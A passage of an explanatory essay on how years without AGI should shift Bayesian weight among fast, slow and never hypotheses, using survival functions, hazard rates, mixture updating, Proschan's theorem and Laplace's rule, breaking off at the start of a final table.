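# How years without AGI shift weight between easy, hard and impossible hypotheses

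## What are the fast, slow and never hypotheses about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do nearly all the mental work that people do. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by most accounts at Dartmouth College in 1956. Forecasters disagree about when it will come, and some people doubt it ever will.

Suppose someone predicted in 2006 that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. Those 20 years have now passed and, by that person's definition, there is no AGI. The forecast may have been sound and AGI is just late. Or the problem may be far harder than it looked in 2006, with AGI still a long way off, or AGI may never arrive.

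Each of these readings goes with a hypothesis about difficulty. Under the fast hypothesis, AGI has a good chance of arriving in any given year. Under the slow hypothesis, that chance is small, and under the never hypothesis, AGI never arrives, for whatever reason. Twenty years without AGI count against the fast hypothesis but don't refute it. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, about one in eight 20-year stretches would pass without it. So the person from 2006 should move some belief away from "fast", but working out how much, and where it should go, takes a few terms from the statistics of waiting.

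### The terms

A woman emails an old school friend at an address she has not used for ten years and waits for a reply.

The *arrival time* is the date when a defined event first happens. In her case, it is the day the reply comes. Until then, she can observe only *non-arrival*, which means that the event has not happened by a given date.

The *survival function* $S(t)$ is the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$. If she thinks there is a 30% chance she will still have heard nothing after a week, then $S(7\text{ days}) = 0.3$. The function starts at 1 and never rises.

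The *hazard rate* is the chance of arrival in the next short period, given no arrival so far. For her it is the chance that the reply comes today, seeing that none had come by this morning. For AGI the convenient period is a year, and "the yearly chance" will do as a plain name for it:

$$h(t) = \frac{S(t) - S(t+1)}{S(t)}$$

Dividing by $S(t)$ accounts for the years that have already passed without AGI. For example, a forecaster might put 3% on AGI arriving in 2040 and 50% on it not arriving before then. If 2040 begins without AGI, the chance that it arrives that year is 3% divided by 50%, or 6%.

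A *mixture* is a weighted average of several arrival-time distributions, one for each hypothesis. The woman does not know how often her friend checks the account, if at all. If the friend reads it daily, a reply should come within days. If the friend checks it once a month, a reply could take many weeks, and if the account is no longer in use, no reply will come. She can draw a survival curve for each case and take a weighted average of the three. Each case is a *component* of the mixture, and its *weight* is the probability she gives it, say 50% for daily reading. The weights add up to 1.

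For AGI the mixture is

$$S(t) = w_{\text{fast}}\,S_{\text{fast}}(t) + w_{\text{slow}}\,S_{\text{slow}}(t) + w_{\text{never}}$$

The last term is constant because, under the never hypothesis, the probability of no AGI is 1 at every date. As the years pass, the first two terms shrink towards zero, so $S(t)$ levels off at $w_{\text{never}}$. The probability that AGI ever arrives is therefore $1 - w_{\text{never}}$, which is less than 1 if the never component has any weight.

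Numbers make the floor visible. Let the yearly chance be 10% on the fast hypothesis and 1% on the slow one (figures chosen only for easy arithmetic), with weights of 40% on fast, 40% on slow and 20% on never. The probability of no AGI after a given number of years is then:

| Years | If fast | If slow | If never | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 100% | 58% |
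| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 100% | 44% |
| 100 | near 0 | 37% | 100% | 35% |
| 500 | near 0 | 0.7% | 100% | 20% |

A forecaster who puts any weight on the never hypothesis has no finite average arrival date, because one of the terms in the average is infinite. A median still exists if the total probability of arrival is above one half. In the example, it is about 33 years. Removing the never hypothesis and splitting its weight evenly between the other two lowers the median to between 17 and 18 years, even though the fast and slow hypotheses themselves are unchanged.

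### Why one known rate will not do

If we leave out the never component and give fast and slow a weight of one half each, the chance of AGI in the first year is 5.5%, halfway between the fast rate of 10% and the slow rate of 1%. A constant rate of 5.5% a year would not match the mixture after that, because each year without AGI shifts weight from fast to slow.

Replacing the mixture with a steady rate of 5.5% a year makes no difference for the first year but a large difference over 50 years. At the steady rate, the probability of 50 years without AGI is about 6%. Under the mixture it is about 31%, nearly all of it from the slow component. The steady rate treats AGI as moderately difficult, which is not the case under either hypothesis.

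The two also differ in what can be learned from waiting. A constant hazard rate is *memoryless*, meaning that the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. This is the right way to treat a fair roulette wheel. Someone who has watched a hundred spins without seeing number 17 has learned nothing about the next spin, because the odds were already known from how the wheel is built. Anyone who assigns AGI a known hazard rate of 5.5% treats it the same way, and must still say 5.5% after 20 years without AGI, or after 200.

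But nobody knows the odds for AGI. In 2021 Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled each year of research as having a constant but unknown chance $p$ of producing AGI. Davidson's shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* explains that each year of failure suggests $p$ is smaller than one had thought. Even if we knew the yearly chance was 10%, we wouldn't know when AGI would arrive, because that would depend on luck. We also don't know whether the chance is 10%, because we don't know how difficult AGI is. A model with a single known rate includes only the uncertainty about luck, while a mixture also includes the uncertainty about difficulty by weighting several possible rates according to how likely each seems.

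Averaging the hypotheses in a mixture produces a single curve. A forecaster could draw that curve freehand, with a yearly chance that changes over time, and get the same dates. Davidson allows for this reading, and argues that one can treat the overall distribution as basic without believing that research really is a series of independent attempts. But the mixture, unlike the freehand curve, records where the probability comes from. If someone later proves that AGI is impossible, or that it needs only one more idea, the forecaster knows which weight to change.

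Using only two rates is a crude way to represent uncertainty about how hard AGI is. Davidson spreads belief over every value of $p$ between 0 and 1, which amounts to a mixture with a continuum of components. The version with one fast and one slow component works the same way, and a reader can check it by hand.

### Which event counts

The fast, slow and never hypotheses require a definition of AGI precise enough to date its arrival, which the term alone does not provide. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can match any human at practically every kind of mental task, at a price no higher than a person would charge for the same work. A set of narrower systems working together would qualify.

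The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026, gives a more recent definition of AGI as a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

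The panel's bar is lower than Davidson's in most respects. It requires performance at the 90th percentile rather than parity with any human, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and permits a much higher price. But it could be met later, because the organisers asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists will *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, and they may not agree until some time after it does.

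The answers also show how a forecast can add up to less than 1. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach such agreement before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians of separate answers need not describe any one person's view. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s, rather than by 2050. The remaining 20% covers both arrival in 2100 or later and "never".

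Small changes in the question can move such numbers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts give substantially different answers when the question is framed differently. Changing the definition alters the question more than most other changes do.

By some definitions, AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Erika Johnson, writing about the commentary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen, Belkin and colleagues say that frontier language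 models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require superintelligence for general intelligence.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported doubts from independent researchers, who attributed the model's record scores to heavy prompt tuning.

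These people need not disagree about what the systems can do. The tiers Johnson describes concern ability. The panel's definition also includes price and coverage of whole occupations, so one person can accept the *Nature* argument in full and still think that AGI in the panel's sense has not arrived. The premise that AGI has not arrived by late 2026 depends on demanding definitions like the panel's or Davidson's. Anyone who adopts the looser standard would say that AGI is already here, and so cannot use its absence as evidence of how hard it is to build.

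A forecaster has to keep the same definition of AGI throughout. Suppose the person from 2006 gave the fast hypothesis a large weight because they were picturing a program that converses well and passes hard exams. Such programs now exist. If that person raises the bar to doing whole occupations at the price a human would charge, and counts the 20 years against the fast hypothesis, they are making a mistake, because the absence of a harder thing is no evidence against an early date for an easier one. Lowering the bar to rescue an old forecast is the same mistake. Davidson's weights and the panel's percentages should each be used only with the definition they were given for.

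### Where the three-way split comes from

In a 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a user asked how to estimate the chance of a takeoff, meaning an AI explosively improving itself, within the next ten years. The user supposed that this estimate would rise each decade as technology advanced, and asked whether it should eventually start to fall if no takeoff had happened.

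One commenter recognised the problem as a search for something that may not exist, like looking through the drawers of a desk for something that may never have been there. The calculation for such a search is called the hope function. The commenter put 90% on AI being possible and 10% on its being impossible, then calculated how slowly the 90% would fall as years passed without AI. Another commenter brought in the hazard rate, which is constant in the special case of a danger that could strike at any time. A third said that after 50 more years without human-like AI, and with no obvious obstacle to research, it would be time to take seriously thinkers like the physicist Roger Penrose, who doubts that ordinary computation can produce a mind. This commenter added that human-like AI and a takeoff are separate events with separate arrival times.

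The hope-function calculation included a never hypothesis but did not really separate fast from slow. The commenter tried several curves for the case in which AI is possible, one at a time. With the curve fixed, a decade without AI could lower belief that AI is possible, but it could not raise belief that AI is possible and harder than expected.

Davidson's 2021 report averaged over several forecasting rules, some of which implied that AGI was much easier to develop than others did, and shifted weight among them according to how probable each had made the failure to develop AGI so far. All of the rules implied that AGI would arrive eventually if the inputs to research kept growing without limit. Davidson therefore added the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, with a starting weight of 10% in the central estimate and 20% in the most conservative one, and acknowledged that these figures were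 based only on intuition. Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an earlier attempt to reason about AGI from the length of the wait alone.

The starting weights must ignore the years that have passed without AGI. A forecaster who gives a hypothesis a low starting weight because it made AGI likely in the early decades, and then lowers that weight because AGI didn't arrive in those decades, has counted the same years twice.

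## How does a year without AGI change the odds between them?

Once a forecaster has chosen starting weights for the hypotheses, Bayes' rule determines how years without AGI change them. The arithmetic is easiest to follow using the example of objects that break.

Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 hard drives, of which 400 are a poor make that fails at 10% a year, 400 are a good make that fails at 1% a year, and 200 are an imaginary make that never fails. After ten years, about 139 of the poor drives, 362 of the good ones and all 200 of the unbreakable ones still work, 701 in total. The poor make's share of the working drives has fallen from 40% to about 20%, while the good make's has risen from 40% to 52% and the unbreakable make's from 20% to 29%. The shares changed because the poor drives failed faster, not because any drive improved.

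Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe this sorting in ageing groups of people, animals and machines, where the individuals at highest risk tend to leave first. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, showed that when each group has its own constant failure rate, the sturdy groups' share of the survivors grows with time. Pooled data alone can therefore mislead, which is one reason *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) separates drive models before interpreting how failure varies with age.

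AGI is a single case, so the 40% on "fast" is a degree of belief rather than a share of cases, but the calculation is the same.

### The updating formula

Write $w_i$ for the starting weight of a component and $w_i(t)$ for its weight after $t$ years without AGI. Bayes' rule gives

$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i\,S_i(t)}{S(t)}$$

The forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the probability of no AGI under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 1. That sum is the mixture's survival function. After ten years without AGI, the three products are 0.139, 0.362 and 0.200, as with the drives, and their sum is 0.701.

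The starting weights in the formula for $S(t)$ stay fixed, while the current weights change every year. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026), a statistics paper about a mixture of two lifetime distributions, makes the same distinction. Updating once a year for ten years gives the same result as updating once on the whole ten years.

Keeping the weights at 40/40/20 after years without AGI leads to a contradiction, as Davidson argues for forecasters who average several rules. The mixture gives a 70% chance of ten years without AGI and a 58% chance of 20. A forecaster who still held the original weights after the first ten years would give the next ten the same 70% chance, which makes 49% for the full 20 years. With updated weights, the chance of a second decade without AGI is 82%, and 70% of 82% matches the original 58%, allowing for rounding.

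It is often simpler to compare two hypotheses at a time. Dividing the formula for one component by the formula for another cancels $S(t)$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{fast}}(t)}{w_{\text{slow}}(t)} = \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}} \times \frac{S_{\text{fast}}(t)}{S_{\text{slow}}(t)}$$

The last fraction is a *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times more likely an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the chance of no AGI by now was 50% under one hypothesis and 25% under another, the absence of AGI doubles the odds in favour of the first.

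In the running example, a year without AGI has a probability of 0.90 under "fast" and 0.99 under "slow", so it multiplies the odds of "fast" against "slow" by 10/11. About seven years halve those odds. The odds of "slow" against "never" shrink by only 1% a year and take 69 years to halve. Each comparison involves only two hypotheses, so someone who can't decide what weight "never" deserves can still work out how far the wait favours "slow" over "fast".

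For the never component there is a shortcut. Its survival probability is always 1, so

$$P(\text{never} \mid \text{no AGI by } t) = \frac{w_{\text{never}}}{S(t)}$$

Cancer researchers use the same formula. *On estimating the time to statistical cure* (Jakobsen, Andersson and colleagues, 2020) treats patients as a mixture of cured and uncured people. The probability that a patient still alive after $t$ years is cured equals the share cured at the outset divided by all the patients' survival relative to the general population. Some earlier studies placed the point of cure where this probability passes a threshold such as 95%. In the AGI example, the never weight would take about 362 years to pass 95%. Researchers can estimate the cured share from the records of many patients, whereas the AGI forecaster has to supply the 20% from judgement.

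### Which hypothesis gains

Applied to the running example, the formula gives these weights:

| Years without AGI | Fast | Slow | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 41.4% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 51.6% | 28.5% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 56.8% | 34.7% |
| 28 | 4.0% | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 54.5% | 45.0% |
| 100 | near 0 | 42.3% | 57.7% |

If the person from 2006 had started with these weights and yearly chances, 20 years without AGI would have cut the probability of the fast hypothesis from 40% to about 8%. "Slow" would have gained more of that probability than "never", but only because it started with twice the weight. The odds of "never" relative to "slow" would have risen slightly.

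The slow column rises for 28 years and then falls, although the slow hypothesis gives AGI the same 1% chance every year. To see why, take one year at a time. If $h_i$ is the hazard rate under one component and $\bar h$ is the average hazard rate across all of them, using the current weights, then a year without AGI changes the weight as follows:

$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) \times \frac{1 - h_i}{1 - \bar h}$$

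Each year without AGI, a hypothesis gains weight if its hazard rate is below the current average and loses weight if it is above. The average starts at 4.4%, so the slow hypothesis, at 1%, gains at first. The average falls as the fast hypothesis loses weight. It is 1.02% at the start of the 28th year, when "slow" still gains a little, and 0.98% at the start of the 29th, when "slow" begins to lose weight. By then most of the weight outside "slow" is on "never", which has a lower hazard rate and overtakes "slow" after 69 years.

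Each year without AGI, the fast hypothesis loses weight because it has the highest hazard rate, and the never hypothesis gains weight because it has the lowest. Only the slow hypothesis can switch from gaining to losing, and when this happens doesn't depend on its own starting weight. With these hazard rates, it stops gaining when the weight on "fast" has dropped to a ninth of the weight on "never". A forecaster who started with only 2% on "never" and 49% on each of the others would see the weight on "slow" rise for 52 years. With nothing on "never", it would keep rising indefinitely.

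The rule also applies when hazard rates change over time. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* mixes a component with a constant hazard and one whose hazard starts at zero and climbs. At first, the climbing component gains weight as time passes without an event, because an event is less likely early on under that component than under the constant one.

### Why the update is not a drift towards pessimism

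The never weight only goes up in the table because the table covers only the futures in which AGI fails to arrive. In this example there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, and the never weight would then drop to zero. The forecaster therefore should not raise the weight to 28.5% today, even though they can already calculate that it will reach that figure after ten years without AGI.

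| | No AGI within 10 years (70.1%) | AGI within 10 years (29.9%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 19.9% | 87.2% | 40% |
| Slow | 51.6% | 12.8% | 40% |
| Never | 28.5% | 0% | 20% |

The last column weights the other two by their probabilities, and it reproduces the starting weights exactly. For "never" the proof takes one line:

$$S(t) \times \frac{w_{\text{never}}}{S(t)} + \bigl(1 - S(t)\bigr) \times 0 = w_{\text{never}}$$

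The result holds for any hypothesis and any evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, derives it from the rules of probability. Before seeing the evidence, the expected value of your later belief must equal your present belief. The essay adds that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. In the first year of the example, the never weight has a 95.6% chance of rising from 20% to 20.9% and a 4.4% chance of falling to zero.

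Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Its expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that beliefs have this property. It also proves a converse, that any spread of later beliefs that averages to the present one could result from some possible source of evidence. The average is therefore the only constraint, and a forecaster can still know in advance which direction the most likely revision will go.

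People often miss that a rational forecast can be more likely to move one way than the other. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky, who had claimed on Facebook that a good forecaster's beliefs should wander like a random walk, while other people update slowly in predictable directions. Lewis points to questions about whether something that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. On most days the forecast should fall slightly, but each day there is a small chance of a large jump up. Election forecasts can show a similar pattern even when the passing of time has no effect. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance might move to 63% on favourable news and to 54% on unfavourable news. If the favourable news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%.

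The error is to hold beliefs whose average revision is not zero. Suppose a sceptic would raise "never" from 20% to 28.5% after ten years without AGI, but would respond to its arrival by tightening the definition and staying at 20%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, those responses average 26%, so the sceptic expects, on average, to become more sceptical. Yudkowsky's essay opens with an older example of this error. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee complained that witch-hunters took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt.

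An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by planning to raise "fast" from 40% to 87% if AGI arrives within ten years but leave it at 40% if it doesn't. The average of those two figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 54%, which is 14 points above the starting 40% with no evidence to justify the increase.

Researchers have used the martingale property to test how people and machines reason. The *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how strongly a language model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief after further reasoning, and it can be calculated without knowing the right answers. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents that choose experiments. An agent's beliefs are entrenched if its high beliefs tend to rise further, and it has been over-reacting if they tend to fall back.

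Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how to check the size of revisions as well as their direction. They measure movement by the squared change in a belief $p$ and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Over the ten years in the example, both are about 0.017 for the weight on never. A forecaster whose beliefs move much more than their uncertainty falls, across many questions, is probably reacting to noise.

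These tests need many beliefs or many questions, but with AGI there is only one long wait. In this model, even a perfectly rational forecaster's probability of "never" keeps rising as long as AGI does not arrive, so a steady rise is not evidence of bias. It is more revealing to ask what the forecaster would believe if AGI arrived tomorrow and what they would believe if it did not, and to check that the two, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current belief.

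### Years that carry no information

Under the one-year rule, a year without AGI leaves the weights unchanged if every component has the same hazard rate for that year, because each rate then equals the average. In Jakobsen's cancer formula, for example, cured and uncured patients die from other causes at the same rate, so those deaths cancel out and give no evidence about who is cured.

A year without AGI leaves the odds unchanged only if every hypothesis had the same hazard rate that year. The "never" hypothesis has a hazard rate of zero every year, so if it has any weight, the others must also have been at zero. For a forecaster who leaves "never" out, the odds would also stay the same after a year in which "fast" and "slow" both gave AGI a 2% chance.

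Some people think AGI was out of reach until computers became powerful enough. On that view, even the fast hypothesis gave no chance of AGI in the early decades, so the lack of AGI in those decades doesn't count against it. Davidson allows for this with a late start date, before which failures don't count. In one version, the count begins only when developers can afford roughly the computing power needed to run a human brain. In versions with a late start, the years before 2020 hardly change the weights.

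A late start needs a reason that does not depend on how those years turned out. Suppose someone decides each January that AGI was impossible in the year just ended but has a 10% chance in the coming one. They will never lower the weight on "fast", because that requires keeping the 10% estimate for a year after it ends without AGI.

Combining the hypotheses incorrectly can also make a wait look uninformative. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* distinguishes a mixture, in which each drive belongs to one group, from *competing risks*, in which every drive faces several causes of failure at once. "Fast" and "slow" form a mixture, because they are rival accounts of how hard the problem is and at most one is true, so a wait is evidence about which. If they were two independent routes to AGI, both open in the same world, their survival probabilities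 would multiply. The chance of a year without AGI would then be 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%, every year, however long the wait had been.

Hearing the same news twice doesn't change the odds either. Once a forecaster has accounted for the absence of AGI up to a certain date, a second report of it has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) shows that Bayes' rule is the only way of updating that leaves beliefs unchanged by redundant information.

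## Why does the yearly chance of AGI fall as the wait goes on?

In the early 1960s, the air conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners seemed to become more reliable the longer they ran. The more hours a system had gone without a failure, the less likely it was to fail in the next hour. The statistician Frank Proschan explained why in his 1963 paper *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*. The pattern appeared only in the fleet's pooled records, because each aircraft had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between aircraft.

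Lindqvist's *Lecture Week 10 Supplement* (2005) lists some of the data. The 13 intervals between failures on one aircraft average 142 hours, and the seven before a major overhaul on another average 41 hours. A mixture of two constant failure rates, fitted to all 213 intervals, puts 45% of the weight on a group that averages 48 hours between failures and 55% on a group that averages 130. Under this fit, a system just back from repair has about a 1.4% chance of failing in the next hour. After 200 hours without a failure, the chance is about 0.8%, because the system then has only a 5% chance of belonging to the group that fails often.

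The yearly chance of AGI falls because years without AGI shift weight from the easy hypothesis to the hard and impossible ones. In the running example, the yearly chance is the average of 10%, 1% and zero, weighted by how likely the forecaster currently thinks each hypothesis is. It falls from 4.4% at the start to 2.5% after ten years without AGI and 1.4% after 20, even though the chance under each hypothesis stays the same.

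An engineer can check whether the rates really differ between aircraft. The University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a physics blog post, explains how Proschan's result helps to tell unreliable machines from unlucky ones. If every system has the same constant rate, the share still running falls exponentially, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the rates differ, the line bends upwards. The blogger hoped to use this to study crystals forming in small droplets, some of which may contain an invisible speck of dirt that speeds up the process. Nobody can draw such a chart for AGI because there is only one wait, so the spread of rates exists only in the forecaster's beliefs.

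### Proschan's theorem

Proschan explained the pooled data with a theorem about mixtures. If no component has a rising hazard rate, neither does the mixture. When the components' rates are constant but not all equal, the mixture's hazard rate falls.

For constant rates the proof is short. If a component has the same yearly chance every year, then $S_i(t+1)$ is the geometric mean of $S_i(t)$ and $S_i(t+2)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of geometric means is at most the geometric mean of the averages. For the mixture, therefore,

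$$S(t+1)^2 \le S(t)\,S(t+2), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)} \le \frac{S(t+2)}{S(t+1)}$$

The two fractions on the right are the chances of getting through two successive years without AGI. The later one is at least as large, so the yearly chance of AGI does not rise from the first year to the second. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper on measures of risk, proves the general case in a similar way, using Hölder's inequality. That proof also covers components whose own hazard rates fall and mixtures with infinitely many components.

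Under the never hypothesis, AGI has no finite arrival time. In *The Extreme Points of the Set of Decreasing Failure Rate Distributions*, Langberg, León and colleagues handle such cases by placing some of the probability at infinity, and the result about mixtures still holds.

Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that the same result applies to beliefs about a single case. If a device has a constant but unknown failure rate, an observer should predict a lower rate the longer the device survives, whatever their starting belief. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version that works one trial at a time, which suits a forecaster who counts in years.

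### How fast it falls

The average hazard rate $\bar h = \sum_i w_i h_i$ can change in two ways. The hazard rates under the hypotheses can change, or the weights can:

$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = \sum_i w_i \frac{dh_i}{dt} + \sum_i h_i \frac{dw_i}{dt}$$

In continuous time, a hypothesis loses weight in proportion to how far its hazard rate exceeds the average, so $dw_i/dt = -w_i(h_i - \bar h)$. Substituting this into the second sum gives $-\left(\sum_i w_i h_i^2 - \bar h^2\right)$. The expression in brackets is the variance of the hazard rates across the hypotheses, which measures how widely they differ. The result is

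$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = \overline{\frac{dh}{dt}} - \operatorname{Var}(h)$$

Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, state the relationship in words: "the change in the average equals the average change minus the variance." They derive it for human populations and show that it is a special case of a more general equation. George Price devised one version of that equation in 1970 to analyse genetic change. As years pass without AGI, hypotheses that made its absence more likely gain weight, just as genes that help their carriers survive become more common.

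If the hazard rate is constant under every hypothesis, the first term is zero and only the variance remains. A variance can't be negative, so the yearly chance can't rise. If the hazard rates themselves rise, perhaps because research is growing, the first term is positive and may outweigh the variance.

Counting in whole years changes the formula slightly. With constant yearly chances it becomes

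$$\bar h(t+1) = \bar h(t) - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{1-\bar h(t)}$$

At the start of the running example, the average squared hazard rate is 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.01², or 0.00404. Subtracting 0.044² leaves a variance of 0.0021, and dividing by 0.956 gives 0.0022. One year without AGI therefore lowers the yearly chance by 0.22 percentage points, from 4.4% to about 4.2%. The 21st year lowers it by only 0.07 points, because by then most of the weight is on "slow" and "never", whose hazard rates are close together.

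The yearly chance of AGI falls fastest when a forecaster gives serious weight to very different rates. If belief is split evenly between yearly rates of 10% and 1%, the chance drops from 5.5% to 3.5% after ten years without AGI. It would stay constant if the forecaster knew the rate.

### Nothing has slowed down

The yearly chance falls because the forecaster becomes less confident that the fast hypothesis is true, not because AI research has changed. If that hypothesis is true, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the 21st year, the same as in the first. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) discusses the general case of things that seem likely to last longer the longer they have already lasted. He writes of a lump of radioactive material with an unknown half-life: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

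When the likeliest cases drop out first, the overall rate falls, and observers easily mistake this for a fall in each case's own chance. Vaupel and Yashin note that released prisoners are less likely to reoffend as time passes, which could happen even if nobody's own risk declined. Suppose 80% of them have a yearly risk of 6% and the other 20% have a risk of 1%. The overall rate starts at 5% and falls towards 1% as the high-risk group returns to prison. They also give the example of oil prospecting. Over the last century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling, but geologists may still have been getting better at their work, because the big, easy fields tended to be found first.

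Some hazard rates fall because the thing itself changes. Langberg and colleagues mention metals that harden with use. For a population, Ord suggests finding out which explanation is right by inspecting each object closely enough to learn its own rate, or by running repeated experiments on a single object. Neither is possible with AGI, and a forecaster can't rerun the past 70 years.

A similar puzzle arises with AI agents. Ord's February 2026 essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis of how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. For every model, the estimated chance of failing in the next stretch of work fell as the task went on. This could be because the later parts of a task are less likely to cause failure, or because some attempts are doomed from the start and the ones still going after several hours are those that were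 always likely to succeed.

There is no such doubt in the running example, because the calculation holds the rates fixed. So a sceptic who lowers the yearly chance to 2.5% after ten years without AGI should not then cite the lower figure as a sign that the field has stalled, because that would count the ten years twice. Evidence of a real slowdown has to come from elsewhere, such as researchers' results.

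### When the rate could be anything

Two or three hypotheses are easy to calculate with, but a forecaster may think that any rate is possible. A convenient way to represent this is the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that spreads belief over all positive rates. It has two settings, $a$ and $b$. The average rate is $a/b$, and $a$ controls how concentrated the belief is, with a larger $a$ meaning more confidence. If $\lambda$ is the unknown constant rate per year, the starting belief has density

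$$f(\lambda) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

where $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The probability of $t$ years without AGI at a given rate is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying by this turns $e^{-b\lambda}$ into $e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$, which gives another gamma distribution with the same $a$ and with $b+t$ in place of $b$. Averaging over all the rates gives

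$$S(t) = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a, \qquad h(t) = \frac{a}{b+t}$$

*On mixture failure rates ordering* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) gives a more general formula for rates that can vary with time, and the second formula is its constant-rate case. The second formula also agrees with the variance formula, since the new gamma distribution has variance $a/(b+t)^2$, which is the rate at which $a/(b+t)$ falls.

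If $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, the rate starts at 5% a year, falls to 2.5% after 20 years and reaches 1.7% after 40. Here $b$ acts like 20 years of waiting that the forecaster has already taken into account. A forecaster with $a = 4$ and $b = 80$ also starts at 5% but is more confident in that rate, so it falls only to 4% after 20 years.

Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that greater uncertainty always has this effect when two gamma distributions have the same average. For other kinds of distribution, they prove it only for the start of the wait. After that, the effect depends on each distribution's shape as well as its spread.

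The best-known rule of this type is much older. In the early 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back before drawing again. If every draw so far has been white, how likely is it that the next one is black? Laplace assumed that every possible proportion was equally likely at the outset. As *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) sets out, after $n$ white balls the chance that the next is also white is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, leaving

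$$P(\text{black next}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The chance that the next ball is black is 1 in 2 before any draw, 1 in 12 after ten draws without a black ball, and 1 in 22 after 20. The proportion of black balls never changes, so here too the chance falls only because of what the observer has learned.

If each draw stands for a year, Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the same forecasts at the end of every year as the gamma mixture with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. Under Laplace's assumption, the probability of getting through $n$ draws without a black ball is $1/(n+1)$, which is also the mixture's survival function at $n$ years.

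But the result then depends on how long a "draw" lasts. With one draw a year, the rule gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year. With one draw a month, the chance is 12 in 13, or 92%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, warn against applying the rule naively to events spread over time, and propose a correction. The gamma version avoids this problem because the forecaster chooses $b$ directly. Switching from years to months multiplies $b$ by 12 and doesn't change the forecast dates. For AGI, the forecaster would need a different starting belief anyway, since hardly anyone would have given the first year of research a 50% chance of success.

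### The long run

As the wait grows, the yearly chance approaches the lowest rate in the mixture. The next table compares the running example with a forecaster who leaves out "never" and weights the other two hypotheses equally.

| Years without AGI | Yearly chance with "never" | Yearly chance without "never" |
|---|---|---|
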